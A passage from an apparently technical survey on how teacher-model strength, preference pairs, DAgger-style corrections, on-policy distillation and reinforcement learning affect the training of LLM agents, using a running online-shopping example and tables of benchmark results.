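No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare step-matched and unmatched whole trajectories on agent tasks with everything else held equal. Both sets would need the same number of pairs and a similar mix of tasks, because otherwise any difference in results could come from the amount or difficulty of the data. The length groups that Shi and colleagues used come close, but they varied the length of the rejected trajectories without matching it to that of the preferred ones.

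A developer can also balance lengths over the whole dataset instead of within each pair. If some rejected trajectories are long loops and others are short, hasty purchases, the student can't identify the preferred trajectory by length alone and has to learn from the actions. *TriPhysBench* does something similar by alternating between rejected trajectories that end in a wrong answer and those that never reach one. For the mug task, the developer would pair the teacher's five-step purchase with the fifteen-step loop in one example and with a three-step purchase of a blue mug in another.

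## How much stronger does the teacher need to be?

In preference training on single replies, the teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student, as long as it is clearly better than whatever produced the rejected replies. Training agents may require a stronger teacher, because a trajectory that falls just short of the goal can be worth nothing.

How strong the teacher needs to be depends on how the student learns from preference pairs. If the student improves by becoming more like the good examples, a developer should have the best available model buy the red mug. If it learns from the difference in quality between the two trajectories, called the quality gap or, in some papers, the delta, then a small model that takes nine steps to buy the mug is good enough, as long as the rejected trajectory is clearly worse.

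### A student taught by weaker models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in July 2025, argues for the second view with experiments on single replies. The main student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had completed SFT but no preference training. Its developers had already built preference data for it by collecting replies from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and having GPT-4o score them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. The study kept the roughly 265,000 prompts but replaced the replies and skipped the scoring. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred reply, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one.

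The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, which include tests of knowledge, maths and coding.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred replies | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data from much stronger models | Several models | 63.0 |

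Training on the best of the three weak datasets worked as well as training on the original data, although its teacher was only about as good as the student was before training. GPT-4o rated the preferred replies at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 in the original data, and generating the replies took about 6% of the computation. The same recipe worked on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on its own developers' data.

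In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from replies by older, weaker models. SFT, which trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full preference pairs raised it to 64.5.

A test with a deliberately trivial goal, changing how many bold headings a model uses, shows how a student can go beyond its training examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 bold headings per reply on average. SFT on replies with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and in some replies nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original average almost unchanged. The preference pairs pushed the student in one direction without setting a stopping point. This helps when more is always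 better, as with accuracy, and does harm when it isn't.

### How large the gap must be

To measure the effect of the gap, the researchers built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They always labeled the larger model's reply as the preferred one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 replies from each model on a 5-point scale, and the gap for a pairing was the difference between the two models' average scores.

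The student's score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu data fell on the same curve. Its gap and that of the 3B-over-1.5B data were both past the point where the curve flattens, which helps explain why the two datasets performed alike. Pairs in which the 1.5B model wrote the preferred reply did worse than their gap predicted, probably because that model was so much weaker than the student.

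When the researchers took the best dataset for each preferred model, the student's gains from DPO grew with that model's strength until it was about as good as the student, and hardly at all after that. SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student, and it kept improving as the teacher did. Even so, DPO with the 3B model's replies as the preferred ones beat SFT on the 72B model's replies. However, this student had already been through SFT on human and GPT-4o replies, so further imitation may have had little to add.

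The gains from a stronger teacher do not always level off. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on maths problems. The same 3-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected answer, and only the model that wrote the preferred answers varied, from 4 to 49 billion parameters. A stronger teacher made little difference to the student's maths scores, but its scores in science and coding, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. The researchers suggest that the student was already too good at maths to gain much more. On this evidence, a student's score on the training task can understate the benefit of a stronger teacher.

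Lee and colleagues also tested whether the preferred answer has to be correct. They used answers from a single 4-billion-parameter model to build four sets of preference pairs from the same 3,500 problems: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Training on each set raised the maths score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and right over wrong raised it most. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. But even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped, so part of the gain may not depend on the labels. In the delta learning study, by contrast, reversing the labels lowered the score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained with DPO to prefer its own replies to a 3B model's, and fell to 63.2 when trained to prefer the 3B model's.

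### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

The delta learning study explains its results using logistic regression, a simple classifier in which each model is a vector $\theta$. The model outputs "yes" for a data point $x$ if $\langle\theta, x\rangle \ge 0$ and "no" otherwise. The correct answers come from applying the same rule to a unit vector $\theta^*$, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle. A perfect model has $\alpha = 1$, an 80% accurate model has $\alpha \approx 0.81$, and a model with chance accuracy has $\alpha = 0$.

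Two teachers now label each point. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label, $y_c$, and less likely to give the worse teacher's label, $y_r$. For one point, the update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, which is zero whenever the teachers agree. Averaged over many points, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

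The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one, however weak both of them are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and pushes the student sideways. If $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine, training helps when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle,$$

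where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three models' unit vectors at right angles to $\theta^*$, which represent their errors.

The right-hand side is large when the better teacher shares the student's errors and the worse teacher doesn't. Training then reinforces those errors. Errors the two teachers share cancel in $e_c - e_r$, so they do no damage. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost always nearly at right angles, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For an 80% accurate student and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the proof shows that at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

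The left-hand side shrinks as the student improves. With these two teachers, it is about 0.096 for the student that is 80% accurate, but only 0.007 for one that is 95% accurate. Training must also stop in time, because the student eventually starts to learn the teachers' errors. *Olmo 3* gives a practical example with single replies, where scores on two benchmarks rose until the student had seen about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and further pairs either made no difference or lowered them.

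The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, without a reference model, and the 90% figure assumes the teachers' errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be random. The proof therefore shows that weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but not which pairs of language models will do so.

### When both items lose probability

Two of the 21 pairings left the student worse than before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the preferred replies and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, both the preferred and rejected replies became less probable. Noam Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in 2024.

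DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected response less likely, because its loss depends only on the margin between them. This is more likely when the two responses are similar, since the same weights produce both and an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. The lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody has compared and which may be worse than either.

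The delta learning study suggests that this is especially harmful when both replies are much better than anything the student writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour. Suppose a strong teacher buys the right mug in five steps and a slightly weaker model buys it in six. Rejecting the six-step trajectory makes a series of sensible actions less likely, and the student may lose some of its ability to perform them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B and 14B models are also both stronger than the student, and training it to prefer one to the other did not push it below its starting score.

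A common safeguard is to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The second term rises whenever the preferred item becomes less probable, so it penalizes lowering the probability of both items. Tajwar and colleagues used this loss with $\lambda = 1$ for game-playing agents, with pairs made from the student's own trajectories. They used only one pair per task because several pairs from the same task had made the displacement worse. Agentic-DPO includes a similar term, and its student did much worse without that term.

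The SFT term makes the teacher's absolute quality matter again, because it trains the student to imitate the preferred item. This usually helps when the teacher is strong, but when the teacher is weak, the student learns to imitate replies that are no better than its own, so the weight $\lambda$ has to be chosen more carefully.

### What other teams found

*Olmo 3* initially followed the first view and tried to improve its preference data by replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and collecting replies from newer models. The new data worked no better than the old, probably because nearly all the new replies were good, which left little contrast within each pair. *Olmo 3* then lowered the quality of the rejected replies. The table shows the average benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter student.

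| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Older data, from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| Same, always including replies from weak models | 56.3 |
| Same, with the worst reply as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large model's reply over a small model's, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs together | 60.4 |

The large model was Qwen3 32B and the small one was Qwen3 0.6B. Pairing their responses without a judge worked about as well as the best judged data. Combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone, so the final recipe kept the judge. It also filtered some of the pairs by length.

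For the reasoning version of the model, the developers also tried SFT on answers from the large model, Qwen3 32B. It averaged 83.2 on their benchmarks and the student 70.3, yet SFT lowered the student's score to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with those of the 0.6B model, raised the student's score from 70.3 to 72.9. The developers suspect that the student had already learned from better examples during earlier SFT, so these answers were no longer good ones to imitate. A teacher can be far stronger than the student and still be useful mainly when its answers are paired with weaker ones.

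In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) applied the large-over-small recipe to multi-turn conversations. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4.1 over GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, and added the resulting preference pairs to the Olmo 3 preference data. Their benchmark compares a model's reply to a request late in a conversation with its reply to the same request without the conversation. A score below 50% means the conversation makes the model's replies worse. Adding 10,000 conversations, less than 5% of the preference data, raised the score from 35.0% to 41.2%. With 20,000 conversations, half of them produced by a different method, it reached 44.2%.

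SFT on 10,000 conversations raised the same score from 30.1% to 42.9%, but it lowered the student's scores on IFEval (instruction following) from 81.3 to 76.7 and on MMLU (knowledge) from 66.7 to 61.4. DPO left both nearly unchanged. Graf and colleagues suggest that SFT depends more on the quality of the model that writes the data than DPO does, but they did not vary the teacher. GPT-4.1 also both wrote some of the preferred replies and judged the results, so the benchmark may overrate students that write like GPT-4.1. Conversation is also much easier than an agent task, since no action can fail.

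#### A result against the recipe

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues got much worse results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026). They took an existing preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked replies from many models, and regenerated all the replies with one larger and one smaller model, testing several such pairs. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the student the dataset was designed for, gained 4.80 points on average from the original data. With the regenerated data, it lost 0.14 points, averaged over the pairs. Six other students, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data. When Qwen3 4B and 0.6B wrote the replies, three of these students got worse, and the other three stayed level or gained much less than with the original data.

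Curci and colleagues blame features of the replies that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its replies and the smaller one in 30%. A student that always picks the reply with bullet points, and picks at random when both or neither have them, will agree with the label 80% of the time. When many models contribute replies and a judge ranks them, the reply with bullet points should lose more often, so this shortcut should be less accurate. Drawing replies from nine models, still without a judge, improved three of the four students tested by 0.4 to 1.2 points over the average single pair, but the results remained well below those with the judged data.

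It is unclear why this recipe worked for Olmo 3 but not for Curci and colleagues, whose tests included the same two models, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Their students were older and mostly smaller, and their prompts were different. Both studies suggest that building a whole dataset from a single pair of models is risky. Olmo 3 did best when it combined large-over-small pairs with judged replies from a variety of models.

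#### When the larger model is not the better one

All these recipes use model size as a stand-in for quality, which works well within one model family. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that preferred the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's, and a student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9, compared with 63.4 for one trained on the size-based labels. Size is unreliable across families. Gemma2-2B-IT beats Qwen1.5-4B-Chat despite having half as many parameters, so Curci and colleagues ranked their nine models by benchmark scores instead.

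A larger model can be worse in some respects than a smaller one from the same family. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.6, while the 1.5B model averaged 71.1. After a student was trained to prefer the 3B model's replies over the 1.5B model's, its score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu data, which came from much stronger models, also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop. But the training also treated the 3B model as better in every respect, including jailbreak resistance. A developer who cares about a particular behaviour should therefore compare the two models on it before pairing them.

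### Does a weak teacher work for agents?

A mediocre chat reply can still be useful, but an agent's early mistakes can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a task takes 15 steps and any wrong step makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 3.5% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 70% of the time completes it in 0.5%. If the two models' successes are independent, both fail in about 96% of pairs. The first model is better at individual steps, but nearly every "preferred" trajectory ends in failure, and whole-trajectory DPO would reinforce the steps that caused the failure. A strong model that gets 98% of steps right would complete the task 74% of the time.

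There is some evidence that preference data can help even when both models that generate it are weaker than the student. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained agents that answer questions by searching for information over several steps. Their main student was Qwen3-8B. For each of 8,000 questions, they collected trajectories from four pairs of weaker models, such as Qwen3 4B and 1.7B or Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, and always labeled the larger model's trajectory as preferred. They removed preferred trajectories with formatting errors but did not check the answers, so a failed search could still be labeled as preferred.

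The best single pair of models improved the student by about 3 points on average across seven question-answering benchmarks. Training separately on each of the four sets of preference pairs and then merging the resulting weight changes improved it by 7.3 points. Training on all four sets mixed together did worse than the best single set. Curci and colleagues found a benefit from mixing models, but they compared the mixture with the average single pair rather than the best one, so the two results don't conflict.

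Preference training can also break an agent's output format, a problem that chat models seldom face. In early tests, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted output from 97% to 83%, and an action that the software can't parse wastes a step at best. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, and the share returned to 97%. SFT alone on the preferred trajectories from Qwen3 4B left the student worse than before training, so the student benefited from the comparison with the weaker model.

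The evidence from *Olmo 3* is less direct. Its preference data contained no tool-use prompts, but after DPO the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of factual questions, which it answered using search tools, rose from 74.2% to 79.8%. Its score on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right functions, rose only from 48.9% to 49.6%. Training on single replies may therefore help with some agent tasks, perhaps because the student learns to read search results better.

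Neither experiment shows how much a stronger teacher would have added. Measuring that would require changing only the teacher while keeping the agent task, the rejected trajectories and the number of pairs fixed. Sun and colleagues tried several teachers, but none stronger than the student. The function-calling experiments by Yin and colleagues come closer to isolating the teacher's effect, although they used SFT. With the same hints, having Gemini 1.5 Pro write the trajectories instead of the untrained student improved results by about 6 points.

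Agent developers have an advantage over chat developers, because many environments can check the outcome. If WebShop confirms that the mug is red and costs less than $15, it doesn't matter whether a weak or a strong model bought it. The teacher's strength still affects how many attempts it takes to get a usable trajectory. A teacher that succeeds on 80% of tasks needs 1.25 attempts on average, and one that succeeds on 20% needs five. The teacher's strength also affects which tasks enter the data, since a weak teacher will succeed mostly on easy tasks that the student may already be able to do.

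## Does teacher data cover the situations the student gets into?

A teacher that always buys the right mug when shopping online never has to recover from opening the wrong listing, so its training data doesn't show how to do that. Its trajectories cover the situations that a good agent reaches, but a student that makes a mistake ends up in situations that the data doesn't cover. To fill this gap, a developer has to put the teacher in the student's situations and record what it would do there.

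### How one slip turns into many

Suppose the student searches for "red mug" and opens a listing that comes only in blue. It should go back and choose another, but the teacher never opened this page, so none of its trajectories contains that move. The student may read the details, return to the results and open the same listing again. The results page is also a new situation by then, because the student's next action depends on the whole history, which includes a detour the teacher never made. If the student opened the blue listing at step 2 and bought the wrong mug at step 15, the teacher's data didn't cover thirteen of the fifteen steps.

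Researchers call this compounding error. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares imitation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice rarely reaches. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) describes a case much like the mug task. In WebShop, a student trained with SFT on demonstrations kept moving from page to page until it ran out of time, even after it had found a good product.

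A short calculation shows how the damage grows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the student slips at any one step while it is still on a path like the teacher's, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case every step after the first slip is also wrong, so a slip at step $t$ costs $T-t+1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

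With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this limit is 0.3 wrong steps for a five-step task and 2.4 for a fifteen-step one. If the student could recover, so that each slip led to only two wrong steps, the limit would be $2\varepsilon T$, or 0.6 for the longer task. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same growth rates. The worst-case error of imitation grows with the square of the task's length, while training on the student's own states can make it grow only in proportion to the length.

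A preference pair built at a state the teacher reached lowers $\varepsilon$ but doesn't teach the student to recover from a mistake. On the results page, for example, the pair might prefer opening a red listing to opening the blue one, but it doesn't cover what to do on the blue mug's page. If training on such pairs halved $\varepsilon$, the limit for fifteen steps would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, but it would still grow with the square of the number of steps.

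Whole-trajectory pairs do include that page, because in ETO the student makes the failed attempts, but the page appears only on the rejected side. DPO therefore lowers the probability of everything the student did there without identifying a better action to make more likely. Training the student to recover requires a preferred action at the state the student itself reached.

### Mixing teacher and student turns

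Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, is an imitation-learning method from 2011 that collects the teacher's actions at states the student visits. In May 2026 Li and colleagues adapted it to agents that fix software bugs:

1. At each turn, let the teacher act with probability $p$ and the student act otherwise.
2. Whoever acts, ask the teacher what it would do in this state, and record its answer.
3. Train the student by SFT to give the teacher's answer at every state in the trajectory.
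4. Lower $p$ and repeat with the updated student.

If the student opens the blue-only listing, the teacher's answer at the next turn is "back to results", so the student learns to go back in the situation where it needs to. The teacher also takes some turns itself, which keeps early attempts from failing too soon. A weak student acting alone often fails so early that the teacher can only comment on attempts that can no longer succeed.

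The table shows the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. In the variant, the student acts until a randomly chosen turn, and then the teacher finishes the task.

| Method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
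| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Mixed turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Mixing turns beat ordinary SFT by 4.4 and 6.4 points, and adding more teacher trajectories did not close the gap. On a fixed set of 100 test tasks, the 4B student trained with SFT peaked at 20% and fell to 19% as its data grew, while the student trained on mixed turns reached 26%. Li and colleagues also measured how much the student's token probabilities differed from the teacher's on histories the student had produced. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 with SFT and then rose to 0.126, but it stayed near 0.10 with mixed turns. This fits the explanation that the teacher's trajectories alone stop covering what the student does.

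The GRPO comparison is less informative because the GRPO student trained on only 293 tasks, chosen for moderate difficulty, while the other methods used more than 2,000.

### A few teacher steps from the student's position

DAgger queries the teacher at every turn, which is expensive with a large model. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, instead let the student start, switch to the teacher at a random step, and let the teacher run to the end. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (July 2026) studied how much of that continuation is worth generating.

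The study first trained its students on full teacher demonstrations, then had them attempt the training tasks. The teacher took over at a random point in each attempt and continued for a fixed number of steps, whether or not it went on to succeed. The final SFT run used both the demonstrations and the continuations, and only the teacher's steps counted towards the loss. For each benchmark, the table compares the best student trained on full demonstrations alone with the student trained using the shortest continuations that met the study's accuracy targets.

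| Benchmark | Teacher steps | Gain over the initial student | Gain over the best demonstration-only student | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (search) | 2 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (command line) | 3 | 7.7 points | 5.4 points | 83% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | To the end | 4.0 points | 1.1 points | 5% |

The measured gain on the command-line benchmark is 5.4 points, but with only 70 test tasks, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On ALFWorld, the gain over the best student trained only on demonstrations is within the margin of error. Stopping the ALFWorld teacher after five steps used 22% fewer of its output tokens than letting it finish, and accuracy was 1.8 points lower, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

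Having the teacher take one step did worse than having it take a few on all three benchmarks, although the ALFWorld difference was uncertain. After one click on "back to results", the student still has to choose what to do next, while three steps might also show it how to open a suitable listing and select red. Taking several steps also requires less computation per step, because the teacher processes the student's long history once and reuses the stored computation. But the further the teacher continues, the more the situations result from its own actions rather than the student's. On HotpotQA, discarding everything after the third step removed only 1.6% of the tokens in one dataset and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

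The developer can save more by calling the teacher only when the student's attempt has failed. This cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, compared with continuing every attempt to the end. When the continuations were trimmed to a suitable length, accuracy stayed within 0.14 points. The method needs a way to check whether an attempt succeeded, which the command-line training tasks lacked.

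### Scoring every token the student writes

On-policy distillation leaves the whole trajectory to the student. The teacher takes no actions. It reads what the student wrote and assigns a probability to each token. For a history $h$ and a student action with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, one sampled estimate of the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h, y_{<j}) - \log \pi_T(y_j \mid h, y_{<j})\Big],$$

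where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Averaged over the student's possible tokens, this is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's choices depart from the teacher's.

In this example, each click on the blue mug's page counts as one token. If the student gives "buy now" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the student's log probability is higher by $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, and training makes that click much less likely. If the student gives "back to results" 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the difference is about $-1.4$, and training makes that click more likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward at the end gives one number for the whole attempt.

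On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for a token the student chose. If the student chose "buy now", a closed model returns the text it would write itself, such as "back to results", but not the probability it would have given to "buy now". Li and colleagues therefore rule out on-policy distillation with teachers such as GPT and Gemini. DAgger, short continuations and preference pairs need only the teacher's text.

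Access to the teacher's probabilities doesn't guarantee a better result. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* used a self-hosted teacher to compare three-step continuations with on-policy distillation on unseen ALFWorld tasks. The continuations raised the student's score from 71.5% to 77.2% using 0.67 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation peaked at 72.9% in a run of 9.9 GPU-hours.

#### The prefix trap

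One reason may be that the teacher predicts poorly from histories it would rarely produce itself, such as one in which the student has circled through the same pages for ten steps. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prefix trap, where a prefix is the history before a given step. The teacher stays reliable on its own histories, but those may not cover the situations the student gets into.

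Their proof separates the two costs. Suppose the training histories at step $t$ follow a distribution $\rho_t$, and the student's own histories follow $d_t$. With equal weight on every step, the difference between the loss in training and the ideal loss, which would use perfect advice at the student's own states, is at most

$$\sum_{t} \Big[\,2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho_t}\,\epsilon_T(h)\Big].$$

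$\mathrm{TV}$ is the total-variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. $B$ is the largest possible loss at one step, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the error from trusting the teacher at history $h$. Training only on the student's histories makes the distance zero but can make the teacher's error large, while training only on the teacher's histories does the opposite.

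Liao and colleagues keep training close to the teacher's trajectories. Their method replays the beginning of a stored teacher trajectory, has the student write the next action, and has the teacher score that action's tokens. It never executes the action, so training needs no environment. It also samples early steps more often than late ones, because later teacher histories are less representative of the situations the student will reach. If the student is 80% as likely as the teacher to take each of the teacher's actions, it is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ times as likely to reach the same history at step 5 and $0.8^{14} \approx 0.04$ times as likely at step 15.

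This was at least four times as fast per rollout as ordinary on-policy distillation. It scored higher on maths problems with a large gap between teacher and student, and about the same on search tasks, where the teacher stayed reliable on the student's histories. But the replayed histories contain only the teacher's actions, so, like pairs built at the teacher's states, they miss situations that only the student's actions lead to. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026), a follow-up, finds a fixed rule for choosing histories too limiting and instead uses reliability estimates to choose which ones to cover.

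### From corrections to preference pairs

The experiments so far used imitation, not DPO. Each method can also supply a preference pair in which the teacher's continuation of the student's history $h$ is preferred to the student's own continuation of $h$.

| Method | Shared beginning | Preferred | Rejected | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed turns | History before a student turn | Teacher's recorded answer | Student's action | A filter for equally good actions |
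| Short continuations | Student's attempt up to the switch | Teacher's next few steps | The same number of steps from the student's attempt | A way to restore the environment |
| On-policy distillation | History before an action the teacher finds unlikely | An action written by the teacher | Student's action | One more teacher call |

With short continuations, the developer needs both versions of what happened after the switch, so the student must finish its attempt before the developer resets the environment to the earlier point. As with branches of a search, the final outcomes are only indirect evidence of which continuation was better.

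#### A search agent trained on its own wrong turns

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train on pairs of this kind in *BOUND*. Their student, Qwen3-4B, answers questions by searching, and its typical mistake is to follow a plausible but wrong lead. For example, it might drop the release dates from a question about a video game and then search competently for the wrong game.

At each step of the student's attempt, the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a brief that the student never sees. The brief restates the question and its constraints, lists what the evidence has confirmed and what is missing, and notes whether the search has drifted. If the attempt failed and the teacher finds a clear error, the teacher's correction becomes the preferred action and the student's action becomes the rejected one. If the attempt succeeded, the student's first well-supported answer is preferred to an unnecessary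 further search, which teaches the student when to stop.

DPO on 2,424 such pairs raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, from 14.9% to 29.6%. SFT on complete trajectories from the same teacher reached 24.8%. Other versions of the pairs show what the teacher contributed:

| Change to the pairs | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6 |
| Teacher corrects without seeing the student's action or error | 24.6 |
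| Student writes the alternatives | 21.7 |
| Teacher works without the brief | 21.2 |

Without the brief, the pairs still came from the student's states, but training on them worked less well than imitating the teacher's trajectories. Niu and colleagues found that the teacher then tended to follow the student's wrong lead or forget a constraint. The prefix trap in preference data is that the teacher has to work from the student's state but needs help to judge that state well.

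*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* uses rollouts to check the teacher's corrections. It also collects new failures after the first round of training, so the second round's pairs cover new situations the updated student gets into. On XBench-DeepSearch, another search benchmark, the method achieved a 26% relative improvement over SFT.

#### Is DPO the best way to use a correction?

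Choudhury and Sodhi tested several losses on corrections of the same kind. GPT-4o corrected an 8-billion-parameter student's failed ALFWorld attempts using hidden information, such as each object's location. After one round, success on familiar tasks rose from 68.6% to 96.4% with SFT but only to 74.3% with DPO. KTO, a preference method that doesn't need pairs, reached 87.1% when set to ignore the rejected actions.

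This result counts seriously against preference pairs, because SFT on the corrected actions did much better. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since SFT also retrained on the original demonstrations while DPO used only the new corrections. Choudhury and Sodhi suggest that SFT makes stronger use of a correction because it treats the corrected action as better than every alternative, rather than better than one. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) points to another possible cause. In its experiments on single answers to maths problems, DPO fell behind SFT for students that assigned very low probability to the teacher's preferred answers, and running SFT before DPO helped them. Niu and colleagues didn't try SFT on their corrections, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the student's states and how much from DPO. A developer with good corrections should therefore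 try SFT on them first, then test whether adding DPO helps.

Hidden information can also spoil a correction. If the teacher opens the right drawer only because it knows where the phone is, the student cannot learn to make that choice. The ALFWorld student reached 91% success when the teacher made moderate use of the hidden information, but only 5% when the prompt encouraged the teacher to use it freely. A useful correction gives a reason the student could have found, such as that people often leave phones on desks.

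### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

Reinforcement learning closes the coverage gap because the student trains on its own attempts. It doesn't require a teacher, but it does require an environment to act in, a reward, and enough successful attempts to learn from. When every attempt fails, a teacher can still demonstrate how to recover from a mistake, such as opening the wrong page.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined what the student learns this way. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO by giving both versions the same histories and scoring their next actions. They used FrozenLake, a grid game in which they could calculate the value of every move, and a multi-turn coding task in which tests could score each version of the code.

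| Measure | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an inserted error where it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from those error states, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from those error states, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model's individual actions were no better on average, but it did better after mistakes and late in the task. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.10. Reinforcement learning thus improved the model's ability to recover from mistakes, which the teacher's own trajectories don't show.

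The gain depends on having time to recover. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks it fell behind. A shopping agent that recovers well from opening the wrong listing is useful with fifteen steps, but less useful with five or when its mistake is an order it can't cancel. Varying the turn limit during training made the results more consistent across limits and reduced the decline in single-step quality.

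Using a teacher costs less than GRPO when the student starts from demonstrations. On HotpotQA, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reached 50.4% accuracy with one-step continuations, at a cost equivalent to 0.37 hours on an eight-GPU machine, including the teacher's fees. GRPO took 1.67 hours to pass that score, and a variant of it took 2.09. Agentic-DPO matched GRPO on retail tasks, and its training steps were much faster.

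A developer can use a teacher to supplement the reward rather than replace it. *StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) uses the reward to determine whether an action becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only to adjust the size of the change. The teacher is an older copy of the student that has seen a successful attempt at the same task. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, GRPO alone reached 42.1%, distillation from the hindsight teacher alone reached 14.1%, and the combination reached 56.3% with its better setting.

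### Which route to choose

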